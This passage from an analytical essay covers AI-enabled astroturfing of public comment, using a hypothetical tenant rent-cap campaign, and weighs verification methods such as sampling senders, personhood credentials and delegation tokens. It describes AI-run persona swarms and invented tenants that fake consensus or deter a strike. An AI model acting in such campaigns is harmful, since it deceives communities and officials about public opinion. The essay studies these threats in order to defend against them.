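Other costs have fallen much less. A fake letter needs a name and address that an official might check, and AI can't supply a real person who will confirm the letter. Getting honest consent is still expensive because most people ignore messages from strangers. AI therefore makes it cheaper to invent people or use names without permission than to find actual supporters, which could make fraud more attractive to a contractor with a quota.

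Many social media platforms require a phone number to open an account. For a small fee, sellers will receive the verification text for someone creating fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks these fees. Over the year to July 2025, the average was about 26 cents for an American number, 10 cents for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Verifying 10,000 fake accounts would therefore cost about $2,600 with American numbers and $49,300 with Japanese ones. Making the accounts look real and keeping them from being removed would add to the cost.

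Such an account could do more than send a letter. Suppose the landlord puts 20 invented tenants into the real tenants' online group a year before the strike. They complain about the elevator and ask after people's children. In the week of the strike, they all write that they have decided to pay their rent. A tenant who is willing to strike only if 3,000 others do may conclude that too few will. Keeping 20 such characters consistent for a year would once have taken several employees, but an AI agent can now do it for very little money.

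### Swarms and the evidence for them

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect fake grassroots campaigns to operate on a much larger scale. They describe a swarm as a large set of AI-run personas that work together under one operator. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated a script, but a swarm could divide up tasks, change its story everywhere at once, find the communities most open to its message, and vary its accounts' language and timing so that they don't look coordinated. It could also test thousands of versions of a message and stay active for months or years.

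They fear most that people will see agreement where there is none. Most of us treat the views of those around us as evidence. If 50 neighbors independently say that the rent cap is a bad idea, a tenant has some reason to agree. But if one operator controls all 50, the tenant has heard a single opinion 50 times and has no way to know it.

Parts of this already exist, while the effect of the whole is mostly a forecast:

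| | Already demonstrated | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied text** | Influent's tool wrote personal letters from short answers | Letters that improve constantly through testing |
| **Conversation** | Campaign bots hold thousands of text chats at once | Personas that spend years inside a community unnoticed |
| **Teamwork** | AI Village's agents plan events together | Thousands of agents that shift their story in step |
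| **Effect on opinion** | AI has changed some people's beliefs in experiments | Swarms that make a fringe view look like the majority's |

Today's agents are capable enough that the technical part of the forecast is probably right. It is much less certain that a swarm would change many minds. Schroeder and colleagues note that field experiments have found small shifts in attitudes or none. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of what it posted, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

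Schroeder and colleagues think the Russian operation was limited by its reliance on human labor, blunt messages and slow learning, and that AI removes those limits. If they are right, a similar operation using AI could succeed where the 2016 one failed. But the operation may have failed because its posts mostly reached people who already agreed, or because strangers online rarely change anyone's vote. In that case, better posts would help much less. The experiments in which AI changed people's beliefs don't show which explanation is right, because participants had agreed to read what the AI wrote, while people on social media can scroll past it.

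Testing also requires feedback. A swarm used to generate clicks gets millions of results a day and can learn quickly. When the goal is to change a council's decision, the only result is a single vote every few months, and the swarm has no way to tell which message influenced it. A swarm may therefore become very good at attracting attention without getting any better at changing policy.

Some state-backed campaigns have already used AI to produce more material. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a site with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After it began using an OpenAI model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive and credible as before. This shows that AI can raise a propaganda site's output without making it less convincing, but not that the site changed anyone's politics. A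 website that rewrites news is very different from a swarm, and none of the American letter campaigns is known to have used one. Schroeder and colleagues mention another use of AI, deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India.

More convincing fakes may also make people distrust real movements. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to mistake genuine users for bots, sometimes because an opponent has deliberately accused them of being bots. Flock's critics have faced similar accusations. The company's chief executive described the opposition as a coordinated attack by activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness", and later apologized. 404 Media reports that a lobbying group has since tried to portray the movement as Chinese propaganda.

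A landlord could use the same tactic against the tenants, especially if an AI agent had written their letters. He would only have to tell the council, truthfully, that 3,000 of the letters came from the same software on the same day. The tenants' agent should therefore keep a record of what each tenant told it and which draft they approved, and every letter should name the association that organized the campaign.

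## What officials learn from mass messages

Even if the city council knows that all 3,000 of the tenants' letters are genuine, it still has to judge how much the tenants care about the rent cap. A letter that a tenant spent an evening writing is better evidence that she cares than one that an agent drafted and she approved with one tap, because it took more effort. This is true even if she cares just as much in both cases.

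### Why turnout carries information

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) analyzes what a political leader can learn from the size of a protest. In the model, each person has some private information about which policy is better, and protesting takes effort. Some extremists protest regardless of what they know, to push the leader their way. Other extremists stay home and hope that the leader decides without good information. Moderates who barely prefer one policy to another don't bother to protest. Only the turnout of the remaining group, the activist moderates, is informative, because their decision to protest depends on what they know.

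The leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expects and changes the policy if enough activist moderates remain. If the council expects 500 letters from people who would support any rent cap, it learns nothing from the first 500. It can likewise learn more when a group that usually sends 200 letters sends 800 than when a group that usually sends 2,900 sends 3,000.

Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, added noise to this kind of model. Noise is anything that changes the turnout for reasons unrelated to what people know, such as miscounting, participants who came for the company, or astroturf. They measure how informative a protest is by

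*(expected turnout if the problem is real − expected turnout if it isn't) ÷ typical size of the noise*.

Suppose the council wants to know whether steep rent increases are widespread. If they are, 70% of the 10,000 tenants have had a steep increase, and if they aren't, 30% have. Without an agent, 15% of the tenants with a steep increase write to the council, and so do 5% of the others. The council can expect 1,200 letters if the problem is widespread and 800 if it isn't. If the noise is about 100 letters, a council that picks the more likely explanation will be wrong about 2% of the time. If fake campaigns raise the noise to 400 letters, it will be wrong about 31% of the time.

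An agent that makes writing easier could improve this signal or weaken it:

| | Share who write: steep increase / no steep increase | Letters if widespread | Letters if not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No agent** | 15% / 5% | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| **Agent offers everyone a letter** | 50% / 45% | 4,850 | 4,650 | 200 |
| **Agent asks about rent first and helps only those with an increase** | 50% / 5% | 3,650 | 1,850 | 1,800 |

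In the second row the council gets at least four times as many letters and learns half as much. In the third it gets fewer letters than in the second but learns much more, if it knows how the agent chose whom to help. Making participation easier does little damage if it mainly helps people who have something to report.

Ekmekci and Lauermann also found that a protest can be more credible to an official inclined to disagree with it when it is harder to take part. In an election, a rule fixed in advance turns votes into a result, so nobody has to judge what each vote means. Making it easier to vote therefore doesn't carry the same risk as making it easier to send a letter.

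Their model also implies that a protest can suddenly stop being informative. When noise is high, people with real information expect the official to ignore the turnout, so fewer of them take part. That makes the turnout even less informative, until past a certain level of noise it carries no information. Nobody has measured that level for a real council, but the damage from fake letters may stay small for years and then grow quickly.

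Even sincere action can mislead. *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann, 1994) found that people who act before an election to inform other voters sometimes add noise to a vote that would have pooled everyone's information fairly well without them.

### What fakery takes from real groups

Bayes' rule shows how much an official should learn from a piece of evidence:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)*.

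Suppose a council thinks there is a 50% chance that the public opposes a proposed rule. A flood of letters against the rule arrives 80% of the time if the public opposes it and 10% of the time if not. A flood is therefore eight times as likely if the public opposes the rule, so receiving one raises the council's estimate from 50% to 89%.

Now suppose a sponsor can fake a flood in 60% of the cases where no real one would have come. If the public opposes the rule, a flood arrives 92% of the time, which is the original 80% plus 60% of the remaining 20%. If the public doesn't oppose it, a flood arrives 64% of the time, which is the original 10% plus 60% of the remaining 90%. A flood is now only 1.44 times as likely when the public opposes the rule as when it doesn't, so after seeing one, the council is only 59% confident that the public opposes the rule.

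Real groups bear much of this loss. Suppose the next proposal would let landlords turn off the heating at night, and thousands of tenants write in to object. The council will drop a proposal only if it is at least 75% sure that the public opposes it. A flood of letters was enough to make it that sure before the fakery, but no longer is, even if every letter is real. With these numbers, this happens if a sponsor can fake a flood in more than 20% of the cases where none would have come.

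At that point the sponsor's own fakes stop working too, but a company that wants officials to ignore the public may be satisfied with that. A council that doesn't know about the faking mistakenly remains 89% sure after every flood of messages, so the sponsor gets what he wants.

When no flood of messages arrives, the council's belief falls to 18%, with or without the fakery. But the fakery means the council gets this clear evidence only 22% of the time, instead of 55%.

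### What politicians notice in a protest

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters influence people in power by displaying four things: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. He regarded these displays as a performance, in which appearance matters more than reality. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested the idea on 269 Belgian politicians. The researchers showed each politician a television news item about a demonstration for a more humane asylum procedure, edited to vary the four displays. They then asked the politicians how important the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do about it.

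| Display | What it suggests about the protesters | What it changed | How fake letters could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worthiness** | They are credible | Position | Respectable life stories |
| **Unity** | They agree on what they want | Importance, position and intended action | The same demand in every letter |
| **Numbers** | There are many of them | Importance, position and intended action | More letters |
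| **Commitment** | They care and won't give up easily | Importance | Invented people who keep writing for months |

Numbers and unity had the most influence, and they are also the easiest qualities for a letter-writing campaign to fake. An operator who writes every letter can easily make them agree. Real tenants, some of whom want refunds and others repairs, will look less united unless they hide their differences.

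The politicians were watching people in a street, though, and may be less influenced by a large number of messages. Their existing opinions also strongly affected their answers, and the experiment measured their intention to act rather than their votes. Still, it suggests that politicians adjust their own views to what they think part of the public wants.

### How legislators treat their mail

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would notice if AI wrote to them, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on those letters to write more like them. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

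Legislators answered the AI letters only about 2 percentage points less often than letters written by people. The gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and there was practically none on gun control and health care. Some legislators later said they had been suspicious of letters that lacked any detail about the district, and of one that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father".

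Neither clue is much use today, because current models rarely make that kind of mistake and an agent can look up the name of a local school in seconds. The experiment is also better evidence about detection than about influence. The students wrote their letters because they were asked to, so the experiment compared two kinds of insincere letter, and legislators often answered both. A reply shows that an office thought a letter was worth answering, but it doesn't show that the letter affected a vote.

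Some legislators now say they will discount such mail. McCabe, in *Arguing with the Machine*, complains that AI lets a constituent produce a 2,500-word rebuttal in 30 seconds, while a legislator who takes it seriously may need hours to check it. He promises to keep answering people who disagree with him, but asks for "your actual thoughts, in your own words". He also believes that machine-written political prose is recognizable on sight, but he cannot know how often he has missed it, and the 2020 replies suggest that legislators miss it often.

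His standard would disadvantage a tenant who has something true to report but struggles with written English. AI help seems to have made people's complaints to financial companies more successful, but similarly polished writing could make a legislator suspicious. An agent that writes to politicians on a tenant's behalf might do better to keep most of her own wording.

Genuine mail isn't representative of the public either. In a survey of 1,001 American adults, 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. People overreport such contact, and *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) puts the true figure at about one in seven. College graduates write more than others. Among people who hadn't contacted their member, more than 47% thought it too difficult or time-consuming, and more than 40% thought members didn't care about their concerns.

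An agent could make it easier to contact officials. But Neblo told Congress that easy digital channels can make messages seem less authentic to staff, who already have more than they can handle. If agents double the mail and staff respond by skimming it, messages will get as little attention as some constituents already expected.

### Why agencies answer arguments

American regulatory agencies generally have to publish a draft of a regulation, invite comments and answer the significant ones before issuing it. A court can overturn the regulation if the agency arbitrarily disregarded the comments. This gives staff a strong reason to address a good argument but little reason to care how many people repeated it.

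The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has said that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters. The quotation comes from The Daily Signal's *EPA's Shocking Actions to Gain Support for Its Water Rule*, which accused the agency of campaigning for its own proposal. The public, however, tends to treat commenting as a vote, while regulators value technical information, according to a panel description in the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*.

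The political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues compared how the EPA treated mass comment campaigns with how it treated comments from companies and other organizations. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019), an account by one of the researchers, covers 720 campaigns and 417 organizational comments on 21 proposed rules. The EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organizational comments, but on average it referred to each organizational comment 14 times and to each campaign only three times.

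The final rules also matched more of what the organizations had asked for than what the campaigns had. The researchers compared requests with changes on five points, including which substances the rule covered and when it took effect. The consistency was 42% for organizations and 26% for campaigns. This doesn't prove that the organizations' comments caused the changes. Companies often asked for a later deadline, which is easier to grant than the stricter regulation that many campaigns wanted. The letters in a typical campaign also averaged 223 words, while one consumer group sent 16 pages of data and recommendations.

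Because agencies weigh arguments, fake comments may harm them less than one might expect. Balla and another group of colleagues concluded in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) that such comments were not a crisis for rulemaking "at this time", and they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. But they interviewed officials in 2020, when form letters were much easier to spot. In the net neutrality case, for example, only about 6% of comments were unique, and on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second.

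### How often comments change a rule

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger study, looked for commenters' words in the rules. It collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission accounts for 30.6 million of the comments. The researchers grouped near-identical letters, then used AI models to extract specific points from the comments and match them to provisions in the proposed and final rules.

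The study found that agencies do use what people send them. Among comments matched to a provision that an agency had modified, the agency directly borrowed the commenter's wording in 10.8% of cases and paraphrased it in another 11.8%. For comments matched to newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of the cases that AI had labeled as direct borrowing.

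These percentages leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, and the researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to any agency response, so the percentages don't measure the chance that any given comment will succeed. Similar wording can also come from a common source, such as a statute that both the commenter and the agency had read. But agencies adopted the wording of 74% of the comments they agreed with and only 2.6% of those they disagreed with, so coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the similarity.

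Spangher and colleagues also found that industry comments were mainly about economic costs (63%) and law firms' comments about legal questions (67%), both of which agencies must consider. Individuals spread their concerns over many subjects, but nearly one in ten of their comments was technical. A provision that drew any comments typically drew only two, so a tenant with good evidence about one clause may be one of the few people commenting on it.

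In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 36 EPA rulemakings and 70,075 comments. They used AI to break the proposed rules into individual requirements, such as deadlines and limits, and obtained 12,243 requirements from 29 of the rulemakings. Commenters addressed only 684 of them, or 5.6%.

The EPA revised or dropped 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, they could no longer tell whether attention from commenters made a difference. Rules that attract many comments may change more for other reasons, for example because they are also the ones that end up in court. Most of the requirements that changed had received no comments.

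Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement also made no clear difference to whether the EPA changed it. The agency changed 62.3% of requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. If it were counting votes, it would probably have changed the opposed ones more often. The gap could easily be due to chance, and some requirements had both supporters and opponents. The test also counts small edits as revisions and doesn't record whether a change went the way the commenters wanted. It is good evidence that opposition doesn't reliably get a requirement changed, but it can't show that the EPA ignores what people think.

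The two studies are compatible because a specific comment sometimes gives an agency better wording, even though most changes have other causes, such as White House review, lawsuits or the agency changing its mind. Fan and Yao also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no matching change to the text about two-thirds of the time they cited a comment.

### Arguments for agencies, head counts for politicians

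Staff who respond to comments and board members who vote have different jobs, which may explain why the evidence on agencies seems to conflict with the Southern California air board's close vote against its gas-appliance rules. People inside that agency thought a flood of emails had influenced the vote. Staff have to give reasons, while a politician deciding how to vote can also consider how many people will be angry, and may care little whether they all make the same argument.

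A large number of comments can also help an agency's leaders defend a decision they already want to make. In 2017, the FCC's chairman already wanted to repeal the net neutrality rules, so the comments that the broadband industry paid for only had to make the repeal easier to defend.

It is still unclear how much letters influence politicians. The Belgian experiment measured intentions and Kreps and Kriner counted replies, so neither showed whether letters change votes. The air board had legal reasons to hesitate, so the letters may not have been the reason it did. A better test would cover many similar votes, with letters sent to some randomly chosen members but not others. To be ethical, the letters would have to come from real constituents.

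The practical lesson for the tenants is to send different messages to different recipients. A housing agency drafting a rule needs a few comments that name the exact clause, document the harm and propose new wording. An agent could help a great deal here, because few tenants have time to find one relevant deadline in a 200-page proposal. Fan and Yao think much of the inequality in rulemaking arises at this stage, before the agency has read any comments. The tenants would still have to supply the facts, because language models commenting on their own in the DOCKET study mostly raised points that no real commenter had made.

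The council needs evidence that many tenants care, and there the agent's help with writing may count for little.

### Costlier signs and who can afford them

If officials stop trusting letters, they will probably give more weight to evidence that is harder to fake. Suppose a packed hearing happens 50% of the time if the public opposes a rule and 5% of the time if it doesn't, and the sponsor can't fake one. A council that knows about the fake letters, and is 59% sure of public opposition after reading its mail, could become more than 93% sure after a packed hearing. This assumes that the letters and the turnout are related only through what the public thinks of the rule.

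Sponsors can pay people to attend, but at $100 each, 300 people would cost $30,000, far more than 300 AI-written letters, and any of the attendees might tell a reporter. It is easier to accuse protesters of being paid than to pay them. Ekmekci and Lauermann note that politicians often use this accusation to try to discredit protests, as Donald Trump did with those against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court.

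Attending is also harder for some people than for others. Suppose 2,000 tenants and 2,000 homeowners care equally about a rent cap, but evening shifts and childcare keep most tenants away. If 2% of the tenants and 10% of the homeowners come, the council sees 40 tenants and 200 homeowners. A member who only counts attendees will conclude that homeowners care five times as much.

A member who knows how hard it was for the tenants to come would give each of them more weight. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, the political scientist LaGina Gause argues that legislators do something like this. She reasons that groups with few resources can protest only when an issue matters greatly to them, while richer groups can protest regardless, so a protest by a poor group is stronger evidence that it cares about the issue. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2022) found that legislators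 were more likely to support the preferences of low-income, minority and grassroots protesters than those of protesters with more resources.

This is encouraging for tenants who manage to protest, but it doesn't help people who lack the resources to protest. Legislators' support may also fail to bring change. UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest* reports Gause's view that there is often a gap between wanting to address an issue and meaningfully improving it.

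An agent could reduce the obstacles that unfairly keep tenants away and have nothing to do with how much they care about the cap. If it arranges rides and shared childcare, more tenants can come, and the council still learns something from their presence because each of them has given up an evening. A letter sent with one tap removes nearly all the effort, including the part that would have shown the council how much the sender cares.

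Strikes are more convincing than attendance, and they also put direct pressure on the target. But a household that is one missed payment from eviction can least afford to join one, even if it has the most to complain about. Voting is much less of a burden and gives every voter the same weight. But officials learn little from it about any one issue, since a single vote covers rent, schools and policing for several years, and tenants who aren't citizens usually can't vote.

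Officials can also do some of the work of finding out what constituents think. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. With a random sample of 400 tenants, the council could estimate the share of tenants who support a rent cap to within about 5 percentage points. A sponsor couldn't distort the result by sending more letters, because the council would choose whom to ask. Neblo, who has run online town halls for nearly two decades, reports that previously disengaged people prepared, showed up and contributed more than those who already call their representatives. About 94% of participants called the sessions very valuable for democracy. He is promoting his own method, and people who accept an invitation may be unusually willing to talk, but the invitations do reach beyond the people who always write.

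A protest shows how much people care about an issue better than a poll does. Telling a pollster that one supports a rent cap takes no effort, so the answer shows what a tenant prefers but little about what she would do to get it. A council could use a poll to learn how many tenants want the cap, and a public hearing to learn how much it matters to those who attend.

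## Checking that supporters are real

A council that receives 3,000 letters in favor of a rent cap may want to know whether the senders exist, whether they agreed to the letters and whether anyone sent more than one. It may also want to know what the organizers told them and who paid for the campaign. Each available check answers only some of these questions:

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Who bears the burden |
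|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-text detection** | Software probably wrote the words | Whether the sender meant them | People who need help with writing |
| **Contacting a sample of senders** | Roughly what share of the letters are genuine | Who organized and paid for them | Staff and the few people they contact |
| **Personhood credential** | The sender is a distinct person | Whether she is a tenant, informed or paid | People without papers or a smartphone |
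| **Authenticated delegation** | She let this agent do this task | Whether she read what she approved | Everyone who has to approve requests |
| **Membership roll and vote** | A group with real members made a decision | What non-members want | Members who fear being on a list |
| **Disclosure rules** | Who directs and funds the campaign | Sponsors who lie | Small groups without lawyers |

### Why AI-written text is the wrong test

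Detecting AI writing doesn't show whether a supporter is real, because a tenant who struggles with English may use AI to say exactly what she means, and a forger can put her name on a letter that a person wrote. Suppose a council has 3,000 genuine letters, half of them drafted with AI, and 1,000 forged ones, 900 of them drafted with AI. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag 2,400 letters, 1,500 of them genuine. If the council threw out every flagged letter, it would lose half of the genuine letters and keep 100 forgeries.

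Real detectors are less accurate. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, note that tools for recognizing AI content make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them, and that people can alter the content to escape detection. They also describe a deception that involves no AI-written content, in which AI-run accounts repost real people's messages to push one side's agenda.

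Whether AI wrote any of the letters against Southern California's gas-appliance rules is still disputed. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the chief executive of CiviClick, the company behind more than 20,000 of the letters, denies using AI in that campaign but confirms that the company offers it to clients. If he is right, even letters whose supposed senders knew nothing about them would pass a perfect test for AI-written text.

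### Asking the senders

The most direct way to find out whether people sent the letters that carry their names is to ask them. Two county commissioners in North Carolina did this by accident when they replied to emails that seemed to come from constituents. Takemura reports that the people named on the emails hadn't sent them.

The Southern California air district asked on purpose. Only five of the 172 people its staff contacted answered, and three of them denied sending their letters. It is tempting to conclude that 60% of the letters were fake, but five answers are far too few for that, even if they came from a random sample. If a share *p* of all the letters is fake, the chance that exactly *k* out of *n* randomly chosen people deny sending theirs is

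*C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*,

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If 15% of the letters were fake, three or more of the five people would deny theirs only about 3% of the time. If 95% were fake, three or fewer would do so only about 2% of the time. Any share between these two is reasonably consistent with the answers, so anywhere from 3,000 to 19,000 of 20,000 letters could be fake.

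The 167 people who didn't answer make the estimate even less certain. If all of them had sent their letters, fewer than 2% of the 172 letters would be fake, and if none of them had, almost 99% would be. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Suppose a third of the letters were fake, but people who hadn't sent the letter in their name were three times as likely to answer as people who had. Then 60% of the answers would be denials, as the district found. If the people who had sent their letters were three times as likely to answer instead, 60% denials would mean that 82% of the letters were fake.

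Denials can also be mistaken, since someone who tapped a button months ago may have forgotten doing so. The district was right to tell Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion. It is now considering a "more aggressive" check and a secure portal for comments.

A much better check would need only 60 answers. The council would draw 60 letters at random and keep trying to reach the senders by phone, by mail or in person. If 5% of the letters were fake, the council would get no denials in 60 answers only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). So if all 60 senders confirmed, the fake share would probably be below 5%. One denial would raise that limit to about 8%. These figures are about the same whether the council has 3,000 letters or 20,000.

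At half an hour per person, checking all 60 people would take 30 hours. At the air district's response rate, staff would have had to contact more than 2,000 people to get 60 answers, and those 60 might still have been unrepresentative. Trying hard to reach a few people is therefore better than sending one message to many. The council should also report how many people it couldn't reach. If 12 of the 60 never answer, it can't rule out that a fifth or more of the letters are fake.

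The council should not rely on contact details from the campaign. A sponsor who invents a tenant can also run her email account, and an AI agent could answer the council's questions in her name. The air district received several messages that appeared to come from different people but were sent from a single CiviClick address. Public records are a safer source of addresses, although they may not include tenants who have just moved.

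Looking people up takes less work than contacting them but proves less. In *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?*, Kowalski (2026) reports that a solar developer found at least 34 apparently false names or places of residence among the comments against its project. According to Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project*, the news outlet Canary Media checked names against voter and phone listings and could confirm only one. The developer had an obvious interest in the result, and many real people, such as recent arrivals, aren't in such listings. Still, a large number of untraceable names is a good reason to start calling people.

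Ohio's energy board denied the permit anyway, finding that the project "fails to serve the public interest". Kowalski notes in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the state defers to local governments on renewable energy, so the board might have decided the same way without the suspect comments.

Residents can do some of the checking themselves. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* is a searchable database of comments sent to the Southern California air district. It can help people find comments forged in their names, but it can't show how common forgeries are, because only people who suspect something will search, and an invented name has no real person behind it to look for the comment.

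### Proving that a sender is a distinct person

Checking a random sample of letters shows roughly how many are genuine, but not which ones. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the California state senator Christopher Cabaldon asked how a small local government could find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours. If four of the 30,000 were real, a random sample of 60 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. To find them, the local government would need some proof that every real sender can give and a fake one can't.

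Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which doesn't reveal who she is. It must meet two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use the credential to trace what she does online, even if the issuer and the websites she visits share their records. For a tenant, it could work like this:

1. She shows an issuer, such as a state office, that she is a real person who doesn't already have its credential.
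2. She stores the credential on her phone.
3. When she writes to the council, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she has a valid credential without showing which one.
4. The council's website also receives a pseudonym that she has only on that site. If she sends a second letter, the website recognizes the pseudonym but still doesn't learn her name.

Credentials that show a supporter is a real person rely on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. A council could accept only one letter per credential, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

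Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. But one person could then get a credential from each issuer. If the council accepted credentials from three issuers, it could conclude from 3,000 letters only that at least 1,000 people had taken part.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. A landlord who paid 3,000 people $20 each to use theirs would spend $60,000, while verifying 3,000 fake accounts with American phone numbers costs about $780 at recent prices. So credentials would make fraud much more expensive without ending it. They also don't show that a supporter rents a home in the city. She would need a second credential for that, and each extra fact she proves makes it easier to guess who she is.

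Credentials would mainly burden people who already have trouble proving who they are. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identification, so credentials based on government documents would exclude them at first. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics. A city that used credentials would need to give people another way to show they are real, such as letting a tenant confirm her letter in person at a library.

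### Proving that an agent has permission

A tenant's agent also has to show that she asked it to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a third party could verify three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has allowed what it is doing. They would extend the technology that already lets people give an app access to their calendar. The agent would carry three digital tokens:

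- **A user token** identifies the tenant through a company or agency that has checked who she is.
- **An agent token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **A delegation token**, which the tenant signs, links the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how others can check whether she has withdrawn it.

The delegation token might allow the tenant's agent to send one letter about the rent cap before June 1. If the agent then tried to sign her up for a rent strike, the association's software would reject the request. The token can also include a link for recording the agent's actions, so she can later see what it sent.

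South and colleagues think ordinary language is too vague to set such limits on its own. A tenant who tells her agent to "help me fight the rent increase" may be willing to sign a letter but not to withhold her rent. They suggest that AI turn her instructions into exact rules for her to review. But people stop reading requests when they get too many, which the researchers call "prompt fatigue". If an agent asks her to approve 40 steps, she will probably approve them without reading them. It should ask only about important decisions, such as the final text of a letter.

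Payment systems offer a way to tie the tenant's approval to the exact text of her letter. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents uses a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a transaction. A hash of the letter would let the council check whether anyone had changed it after the tenant approved it. It wouldn't protect someone who approved a letter without reading it, which was also the risk with the tool that reversed a message about the Paramount merger.

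Permission is harder to trace through a chain of agents. Suppose the tenants' association hires a vendor's agent, which hires another agent to collect signatures. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace permission back to the original person. This gap matters because the fraud in the broadband industry's 2017 campaign happened among hired contractors. Until such a standard exists, the association should let only its own agent collect approvals.

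These tokens also create a privacy risk. South and colleagues warn that login providers could track agents across services. A provider might learn, for example, that a tenant's agent wrote to the council and then joined a strike fund. Adler and colleagues suggest that agents could instead carry proof that they act for a real person, without naming her. Combined with a signed permission, this proof could show the council that a different person authorized each letter, while keeping her name private.

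None of this shows that the tenant was informed or unpaid. If the landlord gives her $20 to approve a letter she hasn't read, her credential, her permission and the hash will all be valid.

### Membership rolls and recorded votes

Organizations had ways to prove their support long before digital credentials. A tenant association can tell the council that 2,100 of its 3,400 members voted on a rent cap and 1,700 supported it. These figures are more informative than 1,700 letters because they also show that 400 members disagreed and 1,300 didn't vote. If the association discussed the cap before the vote, its members probably heard some arguments against it.

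The council still needs to know that the roll is accurate. Under American labor law, workers who want a union election usually have to give the National Labor Relations Board signed cards from at least 30% of the workers who would be in the union. The board checks the cards against a list of employees but doesn't show the cards to the employer. A city clerk or an outside auditor could similarly compare the tenants' roll with a list of apartments and call a random sample of members, without giving any names to the landlord.

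An accurate membership roll can still be misleading, because some people may have joined only for help with their leases and others may have moved away. The vote also doesn't measure the views of tenants who never joined. An agent could remind members to vote and translate the arguments for each side, but someone the agent doesn't report to should count the votes.

### What laws and company rules cover

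California has had a law against deceptive bots since 2019, but it wouldn't stop most fake letters. The law bans using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a newer bill. It doesn't cover a bot that poses as a tenant and writes to a city council about a rent cap.

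Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, addresses some of this gap. Both houses passed the final version without a single vote against it, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. It should take effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the full text, which does three main things:

- It excludes AI systems from the "persons" and "members of the public" who have rights under the state's open-government laws.
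- It bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted or appeared before a government agency.
- It lets people use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

The ban rightly targets false claims that someone took part. But it applies only if the sponsor used AI, so it doesn't cover a contractor who copies names from a stolen list into a form letter, though other fraud laws may apply. The law also doesn't require campaigns to reveal who funds them.

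The third provision could also cause trouble for honest groups. If 10,000 tenants each send one letter through the same agent, the agent sends an unusually large number of letters even though no tenant does. The wording concerns each person's own engagement, so the letters should comply, but an agency that sees 10,000 messages from one system might interpret that wording differently.

Agencies may also struggle to tell which messages come from AI. SB 1159 lets them use a type of detection tool that AI companies must provide under another state law, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). That law describes tools for images, video and audio, so they may not help with a letter. An earlier draft, *CA SB942*, covered text as well.

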